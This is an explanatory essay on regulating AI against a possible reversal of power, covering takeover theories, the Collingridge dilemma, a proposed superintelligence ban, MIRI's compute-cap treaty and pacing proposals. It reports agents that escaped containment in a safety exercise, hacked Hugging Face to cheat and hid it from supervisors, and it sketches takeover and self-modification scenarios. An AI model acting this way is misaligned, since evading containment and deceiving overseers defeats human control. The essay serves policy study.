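# Regulating AI before a possible reversal of power between humans and machines

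## What a reversal of power would be, and why its timing matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, planning, programming and weighing evidence. Human primacy is the present condition, in which people can overrule, change or switch off the AI systems they use. For example, a company can retrain a model that behaves badly, a court can order a product off the market, and an operator can cut the power.

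After a reversal of power, AI systems instead of people would determine the outcomes that matter most to human societies, such as who holds wealth, whether a war starts and which laws apply. Some researchers, lawmakers and heads of AI companies take the prospect seriously enough to want rules in place beforehand, because afterwards the people who wrote the rules might be unable to enforce them. Others think the prospect is remote, or that hasty rules would do more damage than AI would.

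A reversal of power is different from both loss of control and superintelligence. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whether that happens in an afternoon or over twenty years. It can happen on a small scale. A trading program that nobody manages to halt for ten minutes is out of control and may ruin its owner, but it does not govern anyone. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the political argument concerns superintelligence because such a system seems best placed to take power, but the definition of a power reversal does not require it. A fairly mediocre system might be enough if it were in charge of enough essential things.

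### Power over others and power to live well

The word "power" causes much confusion here. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates two meanings. Power-over is roughly the ability to make someone do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and Bales is most concerned with one part of it, the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do.

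The difference matters because gaining power over someone takes something from them, while one party's power-to can grow without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and options, and the patients gain health and options too. The standard argument that AI systems would seek power is about power-to. Money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them (writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence). It does not follow that people must lose what the machines gain. Bales shows that the quick version of the argument switches between the two meanings of power, and that anyone defending its conclusion has to supply the missing steps.

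One of Bales's cases, an AI system that grows rich and hires people, shows how people can keep much of one kind of power while losing the other. Suppose such a system owns a town's port, factory and most of its housing. The residents earn decent wages, raise children and spend their weekends as they like. The system keeps a handful of dangerous technologies out of their reach, as governments already do. These people have kept much of their power-to, and may have more of it than their grandparents had. But they have lost power over the machine. They cannot redirect it, replace it or switch it off, and it can direct them.

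The townspeople may have no grounds for complaint, because power over someone is not always an injury. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit, and nobody would say that the coach disempowers the team. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over people, and reports two views of when such power is illegitimate. On the first, power over people is domination unless its holder uses it for their benefit. On the second, it is not domination if they in fact benefit, whatever the holder's aim. A system that hired the townspeople purely for its own ends would dominate them on the first view, but perhaps not on the second.

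Bales also uses the term disenfranchisement, for the case where humanity as a species loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. If the whole world were like the town, humanity would be disenfranchised even though people still had wages and weekends. Disenfranchisement comes closest to what a power reversal means, so comfortable daily life is no evidence that people are still in charge.

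### Three ways it could happen

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize power themselves. Bales assembles the argument for taking this seriously from earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith. AI may improve faster and faster as AI tools help build better AI and profits pay for more research. The systems multiply, and companies and armies give them more to run. Some systems pursue goals, because engineers want them to or because training happens to produce that behavior, and power is useful for nearly any goal. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that those goals include regard for people. Such a system would have a motive to take power, and its role in running banks and arsenals might give it the means.

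Some people doubt each step of the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on modern AI, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Bengio and Hinton take the threat seriously. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

Even if AI systems gain a lot of power, how much people would lose depends on three things that nobody yet knows. The first is the scope of the systems' goals. A program that aims only to give sound advice on one share trade within the next minute would gain nothing from taking over civilisation, whereas a program set to make as much money as possible, without limit or end, might treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. The second is the balance of ability. To gain from ruling people, a system must be strong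 enough to do it but weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. A system far above it might leave people alone, or might remake the world around them with no reason to spare them. The third is whether force would work better than trade. People would fight back, with the help of any AI they still controlled, so trade could be an easier way to get work out of them. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment need extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. That seems fair, but it is compatible with wanting precautions, since a speculative case is a weak ground for confidence in either direction.

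Gradual replacement would not require AI to seize power. Bales mentions it only in passing, as the possibility that AI spreads into so many parts of life that people struggle to understand the world and shape what happens in it. The fuller argument, known as gradual disempowerment, is that people could lose influence as AI takes their place in the economy, the state and culture.

In the remaining route, a group of humans could use AI to seize power and shut everyone else out. Strictly speaking, this is not a power reversal, because humans still decide the outcomes, even if very few of them do. The distinction matters a great deal for regulation, though it might seem academic to the billions of people outside the group, because protection against one danger can increase another. If a government moved every powerful system into a single guarded laboratory, it might well reduce the risk of a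 takeover by machines, but it would also put whoever ran the laboratory in an excellent position to seize power themselves.

### From Butler to Wiener

The worry is much older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He compared the shrinking of clocks into watches to changes in species, and argued that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would one day do for machines what intellect does for humans. Man would eventually be to the machine, Butler wrote, "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

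Butler was at least half joking, and in the same letter he looks forward to the courtship of steam engines. But the ending contains a serious thought about timing. Butler calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. If that is impossible, he says, "the mischief is already done", and people are slaves who have come to accept it. This does not follow, because dependence becomes subjection only when the thing people depend on also controls what happens. London could not do without its drains, for example, but they do not rule the city. Still, Butler had noticed that a society can keep the formal right to get rid of a technology long after it has lost the practical ability, and that it may not notice when it loses that ability.

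Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took up the point in a 1951 talk quoted in the article *Irony with a Point*. Thinking machines would not die, Turing said, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed the idea. Turing gave little argument for this expectation. He was more immediately interested in how intellectuals would react, since they would be afraid for their jobs.

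The first real mechanism came from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it and so must stay subject to them. His evidence was a draughts program that learned from the record of its games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it. His argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer in general. If a machine acts more quickly than its operators can understand what it is doing, their criticism may arrive long after it could have been useful.

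Wiener recognized that controlling a machine requires knowing when to stop it as well as being able to, a point that much later discussion of off switches misses. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but no longer send signals about their position, so the patient falls over. With a fast machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener noted that such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity.

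He also described a problem that does not depend on speed. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines became more capable.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Wiener's factory owner finds out too late about one machine. Twenty years later, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described how a society can have the same problem with a whole technology. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. Collingridge claimed that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its effects to justify interfering. By the time the effects are plain, "control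 has become costly and slow".

The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have changed the design and use of cars fairly easily, but no one could have told them about smog, leaded petrol or the car's other effects on society. Today everybody knows about those effects, but changing course is hard. The problem is at first a lack of information and later a lack of power, because technologies become entrenched. Other technologies, investments and habits come to depend on them, so changing one means changing many.

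Most people who tried to escape the dilemma worked on the information problem and looked for better forecasts. Collingridge thought this was hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as a permanent part of human life, and held that people decide about a new technology in ignorance, not by calculating odds. So he turned to the power problem and asked how to stop a technology from becoming rigid. His answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where people would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the damage in the meantime would be small and easy to repair.

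In practice this means keeping several technical options alive, avoiding large upfront investment, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs that Collingridge found in cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. Collingridge also described how forecasts can create the trap. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build power stations to be safe. Customers get used to plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast comes true and the planners build again.

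Collingridge's test differs from a general rule of precaution. A strict precautionary rule keeps a technology off the market until its developers show that it is harmless. Under the milder version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, they should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Both versions start from a suspected harm. Collingridge did not trust anyone to suspect the right harms in time, so he asked how hard it would be to back out of the technology. A product with a possible mild side effect, sold in small batches that the maker can recall within a week, could pass his test and fail a strict precautionary one. A giant irrigation scheme with no known drawback could pass the strict precautionary test but fail his because it would be hard to undo.

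The test can still be severe. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. That reading is probably too harsh, since Collingridge recognized that a society has to give something up to stay flexible. But he did hold that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps, which amounts to refusing any technology that comes only in large ones.

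Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can sensibly decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or how much damage would result from not monitoring it. So the remedy needs some of the foresight that Collingridge had declared impossible. Croy proposes something more modest. Ignorance is rarely total (forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the petrol car in 1908), and a society that pursues several lines of development can make sure that at least some of them are easy to reverse. This looks like an improvement on the original remedy, although it offers little help if the one irreversible line succeeds before the others.

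Genus and Stirling, who otherwise want their colleagues to take more from Collingridge, find a different weakness in his approach. They argue that small, correctable steps fit badly with problems that demand urgent, broad change, such as climate change and social justice. They accept that small steps can add up to a transformation, but think the tension remains. They also fault Collingridge for calling for the people a technology affects to take part in decisions without specifying who those people are or how they would prevail over powerful interests. Both criticisms apply to AI. Learning from small mistakes works if people have time to apply what they learn, and Wiener's main point was that people don't have that time with a fast machine.

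The environmental and safety record surveyed in the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that Collingridge's dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest wording implies. Countries did clean up cars, though they began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but its record turned out far better than people feared in the 1970s. The fire at Chernobyl in 1986 killed roughly 35 people at the time, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected, while pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Regulators succeeded with nuclear power because a few competent organisations ran a limited number of plants, each with several layers of protection. They succeeded with ordinary pollution because the harm travelled by known physical routes,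 even when the machine that caused it was new.

AI has few of these advantages. The same article finds that regulators struggle most where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, and where the technology is broad and hard to define. A reversal of power through AI would meet all three conditions. Rivalry between states may also make regulation harder. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, the law professor Shen Wei argues that governments now use AI law to get ahead of one another in the name of national security, and that this makes it harder for each to learn from the others' mistakes. If Shen is right, countries are failing to use some of the information they already have.

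The most important difference, though, is whether people could correct a mistake. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that regulation's reassuring record of lagging and then catching up depends on nature being forgiving enough to avoid sudden collapse or irreversible change. A completed reversal of power might be irreversible because anyone who wanted to correct it would have lost the authority to do so. Collingridge's remedy could therefore work only beforehand, while people can still change course but do not yet know whether they need to.

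It is unclear whether AI is at the early or the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma. Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge never defined "early" and "late" precisely, which matters for AI because it is late for the chatbots already in daily use and still early for superintelligence. People who look at the same technology can reasonably disagree about which stage it has reached. They therefore also disagree about whether to ban superintelligence in advance, license and slow the most capable systems, wait and rely on ordinary law, curb the companies, or give AI systems a limited share of power inside human institutions. Each proposal is an answer to the question Collingridge left open of what people should do about a technology before they know its effects.

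## The case for banning superintelligence in advance

The most drastic answer to Collingridge's question is to ban the technology. Supporters of a ban think nobody can build superintelligence in the small, correctable steps he favoured. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the *Superintelligence Statement*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

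The statement does not argue for its demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, do so at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument comes down to this:

1. Nobody knows how to control an AI system that is much more capable than people.
2. If people lose control of such a system, they will not get a second chance.
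3. So governments must forbid anyone to build one until its developers can show that it is safe.

### Control and second chances

Yudkowsky and Soares base the first premise on the way companies make AI. Programmers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well in training, rather than writing goals into the model directly. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a situation that training did not cover. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar carried energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

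A recent incident gives the premise some support. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A leading company therefore failed to contain systems far less capable than a superintelligence. But cheating on a test is far less serious than seizing power, and the people who discovered the breach were still able to respond.

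The second premise is that engineers could not learn from failure as they normally do. When a rocket explodes, they study the wreckage and build one that flies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method stops working once an AI system could win a conflict with humanity, because everything engineers had learned beforehand would come from systems too weak to win, and the first real test would be on a system strong enough to do so.

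How convincing this is depends largely on how abruptly that moment arrives. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" because it could design still better machines. After a jump like that, lessons from earlier systems might be of little use. If abilities instead rise over several years, in many systems of similar strength, some of those systems will probably try something and fail while people can still learn from it. The OpenAI incident may be an early example. A supporter of the ban can answer that a warning helps only if someone knows how to act on it, and that training a system until nobody catches it cheating may just teach it to hide its cheating better.

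Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the harm from waiting is smaller than the risk it avoids. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, denies that it is smaller. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" and lists what more capable systems could bring, including medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Many of those benefits might come from AI well short of superintelligence, which a carefully drawn ban would still allow. Others might require superintelligence, in which case a ban could leave people to die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could reasonably accept those deaths, while someone who puts it at one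 in a million could reasonably refuse. The case for a ban therefore requires a substantial probability of disaster, but far less than the certainty in the book's title.

It is also unclear how the ban would end. If nobody may build a superintelligence, nobody can test one, so the evidence of safety has to come from theory and from weaker systems. But the second premise depends on lessons from weaker systems possibly not carrying over. If the argument is taken strictly, developers could hardly ever meet the condition for lifting the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this, and suggest that people may first have to make themselves more intelligent. The *Superintelligence Statement* asks for broad scientific agreement, which is more practical because scientists can agree without proof.

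### MIRI's draft treaty

A ban needs a limit that inspectors can check, and nobody can measure superintelligence directly. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which limits the compute used in training instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of an existing model, since that can make the model much more capable.

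These limits are low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is roughly twenty times the treaty's maximum. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train new ones with that much computation.

The treaty would also require anyone who owned a cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to place it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was doing. The threshold is low enough that large training runs on a hidden cluster would be very slow. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them perform roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a cluster just under the limit would need around five years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ operations. It could reach 10²² in under three weeks, but the treaty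 doesn't restrict runs that small.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and member countries could demand visits to suspected secret sites. The treaty would also restrict research, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Unless that research stopped, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit more capable models every year. This is probably the treaty's least comfortable part, since governments would have to police ideas, and research that needs only a mathematician and a whiteboard is much harder to detect than a data centre.

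The draft admits that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that advances in AI could weaken it. Another year of research has passed since then. Still, a ban that held would also keep superintelligence out of the hands of any small group that wanted to use it against everyone else.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest the United States has come to such a ban. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill targets the systems themselves, whereas Sanders had earlier proposed, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed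 a law to protect the public from AI.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is low enough that a chatbot that writes, translates and calculates as well as an ordinary adult might meet it. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. This is much closer to what people usually mean by superintelligence, although a court would still have to decide whether to compare the system with an average person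 or with the best specialist.

The second branch of the bill's definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which comes close to banning a reversal of power directly. A system would fall under it if it were good enough at the things that matter for taking over, even if it were not good at most things. Regulators cannot test for this ability directly, because that would mean letting a system attempt a takeover.

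A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after someone had built it, so the bill would also ban systems with precursor traits, which are abilities that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the six traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits, including inside the company that made it. On a plain reading, "possess" also covers a hobbyist who has downloaded such a model to a home computer.

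Suppose a company wants to train a successor to its best model after the bill becomes law. If the training would take 10²⁵ operations or more, the company must wait, because the bill immediately pauses work on all such "advanced" systems. The pause lasts until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The company then needs a charter from the department. It must also submit its plans before development begins and get the department's final approval before releasing the model to the public.

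Throughout, the department would monitor the most capable systems for dangerous abilities, with advice from a board of outside experts. It would oversee the removal of abilities such as ignoring a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found. It would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", in which the government would dissolve it. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

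The rule for ending the pause gives a lot of power to whoever controls the department. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could fill them within months and approve rules that require very little. The sponsors want to take decisions about AI away from company heads, but their bill would give many of these decisions to political appointees.

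The permanence of the ban is harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for forbidding superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe, and the *Superintelligence Statement* sets out conditions for lifting the prohibition. The bill would pause advanced AI temporarily but ban superintelligence permanently. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban, though he wants an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. A future Congress could repeal the ban, but a clause that lifted it once certain conditions were met would fit the argument better.

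### The bill's prospects and the narrower proposals

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and it is very unlikely to do so in its present form. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the bill's introduction, gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on far milder rules. Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI. Some employees of the leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

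Casar has already moved to a narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Casar then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support.

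The reasoning behind the ban supports the smaller target, because self-improvement is the process most likely to turn a gradual rise in ability into Good's explosion and so take away people's second chance. METR's estimate is some evidence that self-improvement has begun, though a doubling of speed while people still direct the work is not yet an explosion.

Nobody has said exactly what Casar's version would forbid. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, has a more precise idea. According to a report by the broadcaster CNBC, cited in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), his planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown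 controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. That wording would still leave room for argument about when help from AI becomes self-improvement, but an inspector could recognise a model that rewrites its own shutdown controls.

### Would the ban catch AI already in use?

Del Schlangen, in a November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw systems that people already use. He cites the sponsors' press release, which warned that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Schlangen notes that one could dispute whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but that the bill also covers systems that merely automate it. AI systems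 have already shown deception too, as when OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July.

Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is a serious problem in combination with the traits, because developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. More or less every company at the frontier has trained a larger model knowing that its last one could deceive people, and such a company might be reckless if the new model deceived people too.

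Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken enthusiastically about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The pause does apply only to systems above 10²⁵ operations, but Schlangen objects to the ban on traits. The sponsors' argument for acting now is a better reply. Sanders called it "irresponsible" to let companies build more advanced products when their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. On that view, a law that covers today's most dangerous models is working as intended.

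But if so, the sponsors should say openly that they want to withdraw products that large numbers of people rely on, which is a very different policy from banning a machine that does not exist yet. If they do not want that, Congress needs to change the text. It could replace "deceive humans" with a measured level of deception in standard tests, or it could make a trait grounds for an inspection and an order to remove it, instead of a prison sentence. The sponsors' summary is close to the second option, since it has the department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Either change would bring the bill closer to a system of licences.

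Schlangen's broader objection, that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done, is less convincing. Laws against drunk driving and controls on plutonium do the same. Supporters of the ban think the first serious harm from superintelligence might also be the last, so a rule that waited for harm would be useless to them. Anyone who rejects the ban on Schlangen's ground has to explain why the first serious harm could not be the last.

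### Would an American pause hand the lead to rivals?

An American law does not bind China. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right about what is at stake, a country that stops alone lets another country win. Some company heads who would like to slow down make their support conditional on others doing the same. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition.

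Casar acknowledged this objection when he presented the bill. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". In their release, the sponsors note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuse all three of racing on regardless. This is a good reason to make a pause compulsory for American companies, but it leaves open what happens if Chinese companies carry on.

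Sanders comes closer to an answer when he says, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you don't just ease up on the ..." If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, so being in the lead is worth nothing. But if only one country stops, a rival can still build it, with the same result for everyone. Suppose American companies are a year ahead and stop, and nobody else reacts. The first superintelligence then arrives at most a year later than it would have, in a country whose engineers presumably know no better how to control it. If control turns out to be possible after all, a rival government will be the one controlling the superintelligence.

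A pause by one country does much good only if it slows the others. An American pause might slow them somewhat without a treaty, since foreign developers learn from American models and want American-designed chips. The bill's sponsors propose export controls to help slow them. The pause might also make an American offer to negotiate more believable. Sanders has urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. Whether the two countries could check each other's compliance is a separate problem.

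The bill would start the pause immediately and leave the agreement for later. MIRI's draft treaty would bind both the United States and China from the start, which answers the objection about rivals but delays any action until both governments agree. Congress could try to combine the two by passing a pause that takes effect only once China accepts a matching one. Hassabis and Amodei might well support that, though it would give China a veto over an American safety law.

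## The case for licensing and slowing frontier development

Governments could also let development continue on conditions. Aircraft makers may not sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, and drug companies may not sell a medicine until they have shown a regulator the results of trials. Supporters of licensing want something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company could keep building these models as long as it tested them, met certain conditions before each step, and moved slowly enough for safety research to keep up.

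Pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in capability, goes further than ordinary licensing. Drug regulators don't tell chemists how fast to work, because an untested compound rarely harms the public while it sits in a laboratory. An untested AI model might cause harm even while it is still being tested. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

Some of the demand for pacing comes from inside the industry. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, a more cautious request than asking for a slowdown now.

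### Amodei's argument for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the statement over the following months. In June, he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments and should make testing mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must also improve their models more slowly.

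Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced much faster than before, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He thinks a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

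Slowing development helps only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can investigate why. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

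Amodei disagrees here with Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to a superintelligence. His argument depends on most of those lessons carrying over. Neither side can settle the matter with data, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and check that the company kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately because it doesn't need anyone else's consent.

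*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. According to *AI*, a newsletter article on the proposal (Parekh, 2026), the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone, and has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter wait is understandable in a competitive market, but it shows how little one company will slow down on its own.

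Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of the proposed law, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example on safety, which encourages other companies to do both. Waiting 60 or 90 days will not be enough if care alone cannot make superintelligence safe.

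Another objection is that Amodei may stand to gain from a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when he called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leader ahead. The rule could still be a good one, but this is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write it.

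### Four ways to slow a company down

The most detailed proposals are in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It describes four rules that the US government could impose on US companies: a pause, minimum shares of compute, a lag on the models used for research, and a cap on risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule.

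Under a pause, companies would temporarily stop improving their most capable models, including any they kept for internal use. They could still earn money by running existing models for customers (inference). The simplest way to enforce a pause is to require companies to use their compute only for outside customers and leave any surplus idle. The regulator then has to check that no compute is used to train or improve models, which is comparatively easy because there is no permitted training in which a company could hide the forbidden kind. But companies could still stockpile training data for later and find cheaper ways to run their existing models. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to allow some training again.

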